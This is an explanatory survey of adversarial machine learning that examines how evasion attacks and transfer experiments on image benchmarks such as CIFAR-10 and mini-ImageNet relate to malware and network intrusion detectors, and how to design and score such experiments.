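# Image benchmarks as stand-ins for malware and intrusion detection in adversarial machine learning

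## Adversarial examples, the image sets and the security classifiers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. In the best-known attack, evasion, an attacker takes an input that a trained classifier handles correctly and alters it until the classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates evasion, which happens once a model is in use, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training.

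NIST dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, nine years before two groups independently worked out how to generate adversarial examples using a model's gradients. Evasion research then shifted to images. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that most published attacks, including those at security conferences, concern computer vision.

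Some of this image work has security as its stated motive. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) start from malware detection and network intrusion detection, but run every experiment on photographs. The photographs are a proxy, a dataset that researchers study in place of the one they care about. Judging what such a study shows about a malware detector requires some knowledge of both the attack on the photographs and the detector's inputs, which are rather different.

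### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one for each colour value in the picture, and returns a label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x when the right label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while an attacker changes x to increase it, with θ fixed.

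Without a limit this would be trivial, since anyone can fool a cat detector by swapping the cat for a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore fix a set of allowed changes in advance and look for the worst one inside it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

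Here δ is the change to the input, the double bars denote its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong. The search can fail because raising the loss does not always change the label. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs it still labels correctly.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the nearest input x′ that the model assigns to a chosen wrong class, with every pixel value still in its legal range. Their version measures how far the attacker had to move each picture, while the fixed-budget version gives a success rate at one distance. Li and colleagues fix the budget, as do Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *MAPE*, which proposes a defence against attacks carried over from one image model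 to another.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The difference is large for an image classifier with 100 classes. But a malware detector that labels files only "malicious" or "harmless" has just one possible wrong label for each file, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

### Norms and budgets

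The size of a change depends on the ruler. Carlini and Wagner describe the three in common use:

- L0 counts the coordinates that differ. For colour pictures they count whole pixels, so a pixel adds one to the total whether one of its three colour values changes or all of them do.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Under an L∞ budget every value in the picture may move, so long as none moves further than ε.

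The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can give very different measures of the same change to an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, which a person would have trouble seeing, alters all 1,024 pixels and gives an L∞ size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white, which a person could hardly miss, gives almost the same L2 size, about 1.73, but an L∞ size of 1 and an L0 size of 1.

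Image researchers use these norms as a rough substitute for human judgments of similarity. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them measures perceived similarity perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues leave better measures to future work. The budget is only a convention for "a person would still see the same picture".

Budgets also come in different units. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 because they count in the 256 levels of an 8-bit colour value. Liu and colleagues rescale those values to the range 0 to 1, so they write the same limit as 8/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but they had rescaled the images in another way, so their figure is not directly comparable with either.

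### One step and many steps

Goodfellow and colleagues also hypothesized that such small changes work because neural networks are close enough to linear around a given input for the changes to add up as they would in a linear model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For an image of 3,072 numbers and ε = 8/255, the sum rises by about 96m, although no number moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

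The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows directly:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of slopes, one per input value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. FGSM keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Suppose three colour values are 120, 64 and 250, the budget is 8/255 (eight levels), and the slopes are as in the second row:

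| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level (0 to 255) | 120 | 64 | 250 |
| Slope of the loss | +0.9 | −0.002 | +0.3 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Level after a step of 8 | 128 | 56 | 258 |
| Level after clipping to the legal range | 128 | 56 | 255 |
| The same on a 0 to 1 scale | 0.502 | 0.220 | 1.000 |

The second value moves as far as the first, even though its slope is hundreds of times smaller. The third would have gone above 255, so the attacker clips it to that maximum. The result is still a valid picture, because any list of whole numbers between 0 and 255, of the right length, is an image.

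Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and S is the set of allowed changes. The projection Π moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point if a step takes it outside the budget. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. Mądry and colleagues begin from a random point within the budget and, when training on CIFAR-10, take seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. A value that started at 120 and kept climbing would reach 128 after four steps, and the projection would hold it there for the remaining three. PGD also recomputes the slopes at each step. If the tiny negative slope of the second value turned positive after a step or two, as it might, PGD would reverse direction,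 while FGSM makes its whole change using only the first slopes.

Extra steps can make an attack much stronger. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it reached 95.82% accuracy on clean test images. One FGSM step at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 27.60%, and fifty steps of the basic iterative method, which is similar to PGD but has no random start, reduced it to 0.11%.

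Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they allow that isolated stronger examples may exist. In their results, robust accuracy varies with the attack used to measure it. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples so that it would learn to resist them, a method called adversarial training. The network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

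### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and the attacker must have the model to compute it. This is the white-box setting, which NIST defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few people attacking a commercial product have this knowledge. The setting is still useful because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against less informed ones.

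In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box settings fall between white-box and black-box. In one that matters particularly for security, the attacker does not have the model but knows which features it uses. Definitions of these settings vary. NIST counts an attack that reads the model's confidence scores as black-box, while Rosenberg and colleagues count it as grey-box, so a paper's list of what the attacker could see is a safer guide than the label.

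A black-box attacker can estimate the target model's gradient by sending it many slightly different queries, or can compute the gradient on a different model instead. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes the second method. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains a new model on those pairs. This model is called the surrogate, though many papers say "substitute" or "source model". Because the attacker has every parameter of the surrogate, they can run a white-box attack on it and then submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

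The procedure works because adversarial examples often transfer. Models trained on the same task tend to share some of their mistakes, even when their architectures differ. Papernot and colleagues tested the procedure on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each and a simple logistic regression surrogate. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the adversarial examples wrong and Google's got 88.94% wrong. An attacker who has a suitable dataset can train surrogates on that instead, without querying the target before the attack. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target also gets wrong, though studies differ in which examples they count.

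Adversarial examples are usually less effective when they are transferred from a surrogate model, and how much less depends on the surrogate. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% on examples made with seven PGD steps on its own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

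### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet

By coincidence each of the three image sets holds 60,000 colour pictures.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Pictures per class | 6,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Resolution in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 84 × 84 |
| Numbers per picture | 3,072 | 3,072 | 21,168 |
| Usual split | 50,000 training, 10,000 test pictures | 50,000 training, 10,000 test pictures | 64 training, 16 validation, 20 test classes |

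Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the two CIFAR sets by labelling parts of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten classes in CIFAR-10: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and the set excludes pickup trucks to keep automobiles and trucks distinct. CIFAR-100 has narrower classes, such as otter, tulip and wardrobe, and sorts them into 20 broader groups. Within each set, every class has the same number of test images.

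Neither CIFAR set had anything to do with security. Groups at MIT and NYU had collected the parent set from the web, and Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, wanted it for training generative models, which learn the structure of pictures without using labels. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry, the parent set's owners have since retracted it because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information. The CIFAR sets remain in use.

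Mini-ImageNet, unusually for a benchmark of this kind, was created for research on few-shot learning. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced it as a smaller version of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. In few-shot learning, a model must tell apart classes that were absent from its training data, given only a handful of labelled pictures of each. A typical test has five new classes with one example of each. The standard split therefore assigns different classes to each set, with 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, as *Alignment Based Matching Networks for One-Shot Classification and Open-Set Recognition* (2019) describes.

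An ordinary classifier cannot use that split, because it has no output for a class that was missing from its training data. Researchers who want to use mini-ImageNet for ordinary classification have to redraw the split. Liu and colleagues keep all 100 classes, put 480 random pictures of each into training and 120 into testing, and shrink every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Another group may use a different split and image size, so two papers can both report accuracy "on mini-ImageNet" without having trained or tested on the same pictures. To compare their results, a reader needs to know which split each paper used.

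An attack may also take place at a different resolution from the dataset's. Li and colleagues enlarge their CIFAR images to 224 by 224 pixels, the size their models were originally trained on. The attacker can then adjust 150,528 numbers per image, about 49 times as many as in the original.

### What a malware detector receives

A static malware detector judges a program without running it. A dynamic detector runs the program in an isolated environment and watches what it does to files, settings and the network. On Windows, the program is usually a portable executable (PE) file. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout of these files. Headers tell Windows how to load the file and where the code begins. The sections after the headers hold the code, data, icons and menus, and a table of the functions that the program imports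 from Windows. The file may end with bytes that Windows never loads.

The simplest input for a detector is the whole file as a sequence of bytes. MalConv, a neural network that many attack papers use as their target, works this way. The alternative is to compute features first and give the model only those. Ling and colleagues list the common static ones:

- statistics of the byte sequence, such as how often short runs of bytes occur;
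- readable strings, for example file names and internet addresses, recorded as present or absent or as counts;
- header information, such as the file's size, the number and sizes of its sections, and how many functions it imports.

EMBER, another frequent target, combines features of all these kinds into one long list of numbers for each program.

Some researchers turn the file into a picture. A byte takes a value from 0 to 255, as a grey pixel does, so software can arrange the bytes in rows and pass the result to an image classifier. Unlike a pixel, however, a byte may be part of a program instruction, and changing it can make the program do something else or crash. The files also vary in length, from several kilobytes to several gigabytes according to Rosenberg and colleagues, while a CIFAR picture always has 3,072 values.

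Android programs need separate detectors because their file format and operating system are different. An Android app is a package containing compiled code and a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, among other things. A common kind of detector represents the app as a very long list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it asks to send text messages, calls a certain system function or contains a certain web address. Nearly all the answers for any one app are "no". Each answer is recorded as 0 or 1, so there is no equivalent of the small, eight-level change in the worked example.

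### What a network intrusion detector receives

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and flags what looks like an attack. Some detectors work on packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. Each packet has a header with fields such as addresses, port numbers and the protocol, and most also carry a payload, the content being sent. A detector may take as input the raw bytes or the values of particular fields.

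Many other security classifiers work on flows. A flow is the set of packets sent between the same two addresses and ports, using the same protocol, during one period of time. Monitoring software reduces it to a row of statistics: its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, the average packet size, and the gaps between packets. The classifier receives only that row. A row may mix seconds, bytes, counts and a code for the protocol, so a single ε for the whole row means little until someone chooses how to scale each column.

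Problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs, packets or photographs. Feature space is the set of number lists that software computes from those objects and passes to a classifier. For a photograph the two are nearly the same, because the numbers are the picture's pixel values. But when a list of numbers is altered to fool a malware detector, there is generally no known way to turn it back into a program that runs.

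## Why researchers test on images, and when that is reasonable

Whether it is reasonable to study malware detection using images depends on the research question. Almost any classification task is enough for a first look at whether two neural networks tend to make the same mistakes, but no image set can show how often a particular detector would miss altered malware. The reasons researchers give for choosing images are mostly practical, and they justify the choice better when the question is about neural networks in general than when it is about a particular product.

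### The reasons researchers give

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) propose a defence for classifiers that companies host online. It stores each user's recent queries and flags anyone who sends many near-identical ones, as black-box attackers do when they search for an adversarial example. They gave three reasons for testing it on CIFAR-10. It was the most popular dataset for work on adversarial examples, nobody had a working defence for ImageNet, and a CIFAR-10 network took far less compute to train, so they could run many more experiments. Their network reached 92% accuracy using a single consumer graphics card.

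The point about ImageNet is weaker now that RobustBench, a public benchmark from which anyone can download defended models, covers ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) used 21 defended ImageNet models and 71 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. They found that a company can make its model easier to attack merely by disclosing that the model is defended. To test this, they needed many defended and undefended models. They chose image classification because a decade of research had produced established benchmarks and many public attacks and defences.

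The scale of their experiment shows how useful the existing stock of defended image models is. On CIFAR-10 alone, nine attacks, four kinds of surrogate, 78 target models and 10,000 test images come to about 28 million classifications. Even so, using every defended model as a surrogate was impractical, so they picked the weakest, the median and the strongest. A team that first had to build 71 defended malware detectors would probably never start a comparable experiment.

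Popular datasets also tend to become more popular, because each new paper that uses one gives later researchers another result to compare with. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of research on copying models by querying them, counts 38 papers that used CIFAR-10. MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, comes next with 21, and CIFAR-100 has 8. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) also lists balanced classes and moderate resolution as advantages of CIFAR-10. Balance makes plain accuracy easy to interpret, because a model can't score well by always guessing the same class. Real network traffic is far less balanced, since nearly all of it is harmless.

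Researchers who test on images can also skip a check that programs require. An attack counts only if the altered input still deserves its original label. With a small L∞ budget, researchers can assume that a picture within 8/255 of a cat still shows a cat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as passing labels from known points to their neighbours, and observe that the rest of the input space is hard to evaluate automatically. Without some such rule, nobody could score 28 million classifications. The rule is crude, though, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

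Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, ask why most adversarial research concerns vision, when ransomware developers have a clear motive to evade detectors and few people have a motive to get a cat classified as a dog. They answer that image recognition is a popular subject, and that an end-to-end attack on a malware detector has to produce a working file, which is harder than producing a picture. Changing a byte can break the program. The attacker also has to deal with detectors that combine several types of feature. Some features are much harder to alter than others, and changing one can affect another, whereas pixels are all equally easy to change. A program may also take different paths depending on its input, and an altered version has to work on all of them.

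Real attackers also face the difficulty behind this last reason for using images, so an image study leaves out much of what might protect a malware detector.

### Studies that use images alongside malware

Some researchers test the same method on both images and malware. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, designed a defence for malware detectors and also tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to show that it was general. Their network sets a random share of its inputs to zero during both training and use, so an attacker cannot know which altered inputs will be zeroed. The malware data came from Windows audit logs and represented each program as 10,000 yes-or-no features, which recorded whether particular events or short sequences of events had occurred.

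Wang and colleagues needed different attack rules for images and malware. For images, they changed every pixel value by a fixed step, as FGSM does. For malware, they added at most ten actions to each program and removed none, because removing an action might break the program. They attacked only the malicious samples, since a malware author has no reason to get a harmless program flagged.

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) say they chose malware detection because it has real adversaries, and images because adversarial research has used them heavily. Their software compares how a network's neurons respond to clean and attacked inputs, then adjusts or switches off those that respond differently. They ran six attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one on each of two Windows malware detectors. The image attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of its full range (ε =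 0.3), nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. A colour value of 128 could end up anywhere from 52 to 204, which a person would certainly notice. Their CIFAR-10 results are therefore not comparable with those from studies that use the usual limit. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and the two malware datasets from *DeepProv* to test whether a related method for detecting adversarial examples extends beyond images.

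Researchers also apply ideas from security to images. An attacker's network traffic has to do its damage while looking normal to an intrusion detection system. *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings* (Kaya, 2023) adapts this constraint to an attack on image classifiers, in which the altered pictures have to fool the classifier and also statistically resemble ordinary pictures at every layer of the network. On CIFAR-10, a statistical detector caught every batch of 30 pictures altered with PGD. It caught fewer than 1% of the batches of 100 made with the new attack, although 97% of those pictures fooled the classifier.

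That experiment involved no network traffic. For a later chapter on malware, Kaya switched to records of real programs and found that detectors trained on programs running in a controlled environment did poorly on programs running in realistic ones. This weakness required no adversarial examples, and no experiment on photographs would have revealed it.

### The objection that nobody attacks this way

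Gilmer and colleagues object more to the rules set for the attacker than to the use of images. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the attacker receives a random input from the data and has to fool the classifier without changing that input by more than a fixed amount. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and could not find a compelling one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

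Gilmer and colleagues include malware among their cases. A malware author can submit any program that still does its job. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that an attacker with this freedom would start from a randomly chosen sample and care how many of the defender's features had changed. The objection applies to the ten-feature limit of Wang and colleagues as much as to a limit on how much an image may change, so moving to malware data does not by itself answer it.

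They also describe an attacker who simply submits unaltered inputs until one gets through. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on clean inputs. Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 target models averaged 94.02% accuracy on clean images without a defence and 87.72% with one. At these rates, an attacker who submitted ten random images would get at least one error about 46% of the time against an undefended model and about 73% of the time against a defended one.

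Resistance to small changes also does not seem to protect a model against other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background around each digit, by any amount, the defence failed every time. When they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, the median number of tries before an error was six. The digit remained readable in both cases.

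Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, helped to start the research on small perturbations. He replies in the paper that such work can be useful basic research into how deep networks behave, and may later matter for security. He also argues that, for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The authors as a group allow for such research, but suggest that researchers present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning and stop presenting them as contributions to security.

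Testing on images is easier to justify for transfer experiments than for defence papers. Transfer experiments test whether models share errors, which is worth knowing even if nobody will ever need to alter a photograph by 8/255. A paper that measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and calls the result protection is much harder to justify, because protection depends on what attackers actually do.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

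An experiment on images can support the claim that a method works at all on images, that a mechanism explains an effect there, that one method outperforms another, or that a rate has a certain value. Extending any of these claims to a security classifier requires further evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the claim.

One clear success on images is enough to show that a method works at all. For example, Chen and colleagues set their defence to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. One standard attack triggered it 288 times on average before producing a single adversarial example, and another triggered it 6,377 times. Showing that a method works on malware detectors requires a success on a malware detector. A successful attack must be realisable, meaning that the altered program still runs, still does what its author wants, and gets past the detector. A successful defence must survive an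 adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Defences tend to look good until they are tested this way. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could point to 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported.

Researchers would also have to rebuild part of Chen and colleagues' defence before testing it on malware. It uses a network trained on rotated, cropped and brightened pictures to determine whether two queries are similar, but changes such as brightening don't apply to programs.

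A mechanism found in image experiments carries over to malware detection only if the conditions it depends on also hold there. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the result of many tiny changes adding up across thousands of inputs. If a malware detector uses yes-or-no features and the attacker can change only ten of them, tiny changes are impossible. If the detector is also linear, its score can move by at most the sum of the ten weights most useful to the attacker. The detector may still be easy to fool, but the cause would be a few heavily weighted features. To claim that a mechanism applies to malware, a researcher should vary the supposed cause and check whether the effect follows, for instance by comparing detectors that rely on a few features with detectors that spread their weight over many.

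Experiments by Ben Hmida and colleagues show how testing on images can mislead researchers about which layers of a malware detector to repair. They report that repairing a network's early layers helps most, and explain that attacks disturb those layers first. In their malware detector, trained on EMBER, repairing the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0.05% to 77.16%, compared with 84.34% when they repaired every layer. But in their ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, repairing the first layer raised accuracy under FGSM only from 11.08% to 14.30%, while repairing a much later block raised it to 58.19%.

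**One method ranks above another.** Wang and colleagues compared the same five training methods on all three of their datasets. One of them, dropout, is a common technique that switches off random neurons during training. The figures are accuracy on adversarial examples, in per cent, with the smallest of their three step sizes for the pictures:

| Training method | Malware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
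| Ordinary | 30.00 | 8.19 | 19.48 |
| Dropout | 13.96 | 19.51 | 17.43 |
| Adversarial training | 26.07 | 67.68 | 33.97 |
| Random zeroing of inputs | 62.30 | 83.69 | 67.85 |
| Adversarial training with random zeroing | 68.77 | 91.28 | 71.03 |

The combined method ranked first on every dataset, so the best method on images was also the best on malware. But adversarial training, which clearly improved results on both image sets, did slightly worse than ordinary training on the malware detector.

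The ranking of the strongest methods can also change between images and malware. The repairs of Ben Hmida and colleagues beat a leading form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 63.29% against 35.20% under PGD, but narrowly lost to it on both malware sets. On CIFAR-10, an extra detector helped by deciding when to apply the repairs. A method that wins on images is therefore worth trying on malware, but ranking it against its rivals requires running all of them on malware, under the same attack rules and with each one tuned for that data. Tuning matters because suitable settings can differ between the two kinds of data. Wang and colleagues, for example, settled on zeroing 80% of the features for malware but only 50% of the inputs for images.

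A rate applies only to the model, dataset, attack and budget used to measure it. In the table, random zeroing scores 62.30% on malware and 67.85% on CIFAR-10, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The CIFAR-10 figure falls to 41.29% with the largest step size, and no step size for pixels corresponds to ten extra events in an audit log. Anyone who wants a rate for a security classifier has to measure it on that classifier, with realistic data, altered objects that still work, and the alarm threshold its operators would use.

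### Choosing among the three image sets

CIFAR-10 is the sensible default for a transfer study. Experiments on it take little compute, it has by far the most published results of the three, and researchers can download dozens of defended models instead of training them.

CIFAR-100 takes about as much compute to train on as CIFAR-10 and suits questions in which the number of classes matters, such as targeted attacks or a classifier that sorts malware into many families. It is a worse stand-in for a detector with two labels, because an untargeted attack on CIFAR-100 succeeds if the model mistakes an otter for a beaver, whereas a malware author has to get malware labeled as benign. Grouping the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles, and counting only errors that cross between the groups, would imitate such a detector more closely. Researchers could still use existing ten-class models, as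 long as the attack aims to cross between the same two groups.

Mini-ImageNet is useful for checking whether a result holds at higher resolution. At 84 by 84 pixels, its pictures have about 6.9 times as many pixels as CIFAR's, and the computation a convolutional network needs grows roughly in proportion. At 64 by 64, the size Liu and colleagues used, the factor is four. Enlarging pictures to 224 by 224, as Li and colleagues did with CIFAR, gives up the lower computation of small pictures without adding detail.

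The perturbation budget ε also needs some thought because, other things being equal, the same ε does more damage when the attacker can change more input values. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The main drawback of mini-ImageNet is that it has no common split for ordinary classification, so a team will probably have to train its own models for comparison.

A team with time for only one more dataset after CIFAR-10 would often do better to choose a malware set than another image set. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training helped on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so testing on the second image set did not reveal the drop on malware.

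## How to run and score a transfer experiment on images

The results of a transfer experiment go in a table, where each row is a surrogate model, each column is a target model, and each cell holds the transfer rate from the surrogate to the target. Computing the rates is routine. Misleading results usually come from earlier decisions about which models to include, which images to count, or how much each image may be changed.

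The study by Li and colleagues is a good worked example because its design is simple and it reports nearly all the settings. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, had begun to appear in malware and intrusion detectors. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers are better surrogates for an attacker than the older convolutional networks, and whether they are harder to attack.

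### Choosing and training the models

They used six image classifiers:

| Model | Type, as the paper labels it | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 86.6 |
| DeiT | Hybrid | 86.6 |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 86.5 |
| Swin | Hybrid | 71.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 60.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 25.6 |

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other.

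The "hybrid" label is loose. DeiT contains no convolutions and counts as a hybrid only because it was trained partly to match the outputs of a convolutional network. All three hybrids use attention, so the set has four attention-based models and two convolutional ones. The paper's conclusions about pure transformers are based on a single ViT.

All six models were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Li and colleagues then used linear probing to adapt them to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which meant freezing the network and training only a new final layer for each dataset. STL-10 has 13,000 labelled pictures in ten classes, each 96 by 96 pixels. These pictures come from ImageNet, so the models may already have trained on some of the test pictures.

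Freezing saves a lot of computing, but it may also make the targets easier to fool. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones, on four datasets that included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A backbone is the pretrained part of a network, which turns a picture into features for the final layers to classify. The team retrained every weight in some classifiers, and in others trained only the one or three layers they had added at the end. They then ran attacks between about 20,000 pairs of classifiers with the same backbone.

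When only the last layers of the target were new, attacks through a surrogate worked almost as well as attacks with full access to the target. Retraining the whole network made the target much harder to fool. Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no surrogate classifier and runs PGD on the public backbone alone, pushing the picture's features as far as possible from their original direction. It worked better than nearly all the surrogate attacks. It also beat a black-box attack that queries the target, but that comparison is weak because they allowed the black-box attack ten queries per picture, and their paper says such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

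Li and colleagues used six models, each with a different backbone, so this result does not apply directly to their models. But it suggests their transfer rates would fall if they retrained the targets in full.

### Filtering the images

The next step is to throw away every test image that any of the models gets wrong before an attack. For Li and colleagues this left:

| Dataset | Test images | Correct on all six models | Share kept |
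|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 7,308 | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4,542 | 45% |
| STL-10 | 8,000 | 7,517 | 94% |

If the test set includes pictures that the target model already misclassifies, those mistakes count as successful attacks. The undefended ResNet-34 that Liu and colleagues trained on mini-ImageNet misclassifies 23.63% of clean test pictures, so an attack that changed nothing would appear to succeed at that rate.

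*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and reruns them under common settings. One target, an adversarially trained model, misclassifies about 40% of the examples almost regardless of the attack used. The rate is 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for iterative FGSM, and 41.9% for VMI-FGSM, which is far stronger against undefended models. Since the rate barely changes, most of these errors are probably on images the model would misclassify without an attack.

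Filtering has a drawback too, because it keeps the easy images. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results describe only the 45% of test images that were easy for all six models. Adding one weak model would shrink that share and change every cell in the table, including those that don't involve the weak model.

It also matters which models the filter covers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked 18 ImageNet models from seven surrogates. They kept 5,000 images that all seven surrogates classified correctly, but did not require the other 11 targets to classify them correctly. Four of those 11 were spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, and they had some of the highest transfer rates in the study. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fragility of spiking networks, but part of it could be due to mistakes these networks already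 made on the unmodified images.

Yu and colleagues also use a different denominator from Li and colleagues. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 examples, 800 of them fool the surrogate, and 400 of those 800 also fool the target. Li and colleagues' formula gives a transfer rate of at least 40%, because it divides by all 1,000 examples and also counts any that fooled only the target. Yu and colleagues divide by the 800 and get 50%. The two rates are close when the attack nearly always fools the surrogate, as PGD does on an undefended network, but they can differ a lot when the surrogate is hard to fool.

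### Crafting the examples and choosing a budget

Li and colleagues ran PGD on each model with a budget of 4/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. They used each of the six models to craft one adversarial example from each of the 19,367 images in the three filtered sets, for a total of 116,202 examples. Testing each example on all six models takes 697,212 classifications.

They chose a budget of 4/255 because at 8/255 many models reached a transfer rate of 100%, so those models couldn't be ranked against each other. Lowering the budget until the rates differ is a sensible way to compare models, but the rates then depend on a budget chosen to make them differ.

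Saturation at 8/255 is also unusual. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports that a conventional attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, with success rates of 5% at 4/255, 15% at 8/255 and 43% at 16/255. Yu and colleagues got 49% for the same pair using PGD at 16/255. Li and colleagues' targets therefore look unusually fragile. Frozen backbones are a plausible reason, though the datasets also differ.

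Large budgets are still common. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of testing untargeted attacks at 16/255. They argue that an attack of that size may damage the picture enough to confuse any classifier, without finding a weakness that the models share. The best of the seven attacks they tested fell from an average transfer rate of 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. Damage alone can't explain the higher rate, since plain PGD transferred only 6.2% of the time at 16/255. But the drop does show that a transfer rate means little unless the budget is known.

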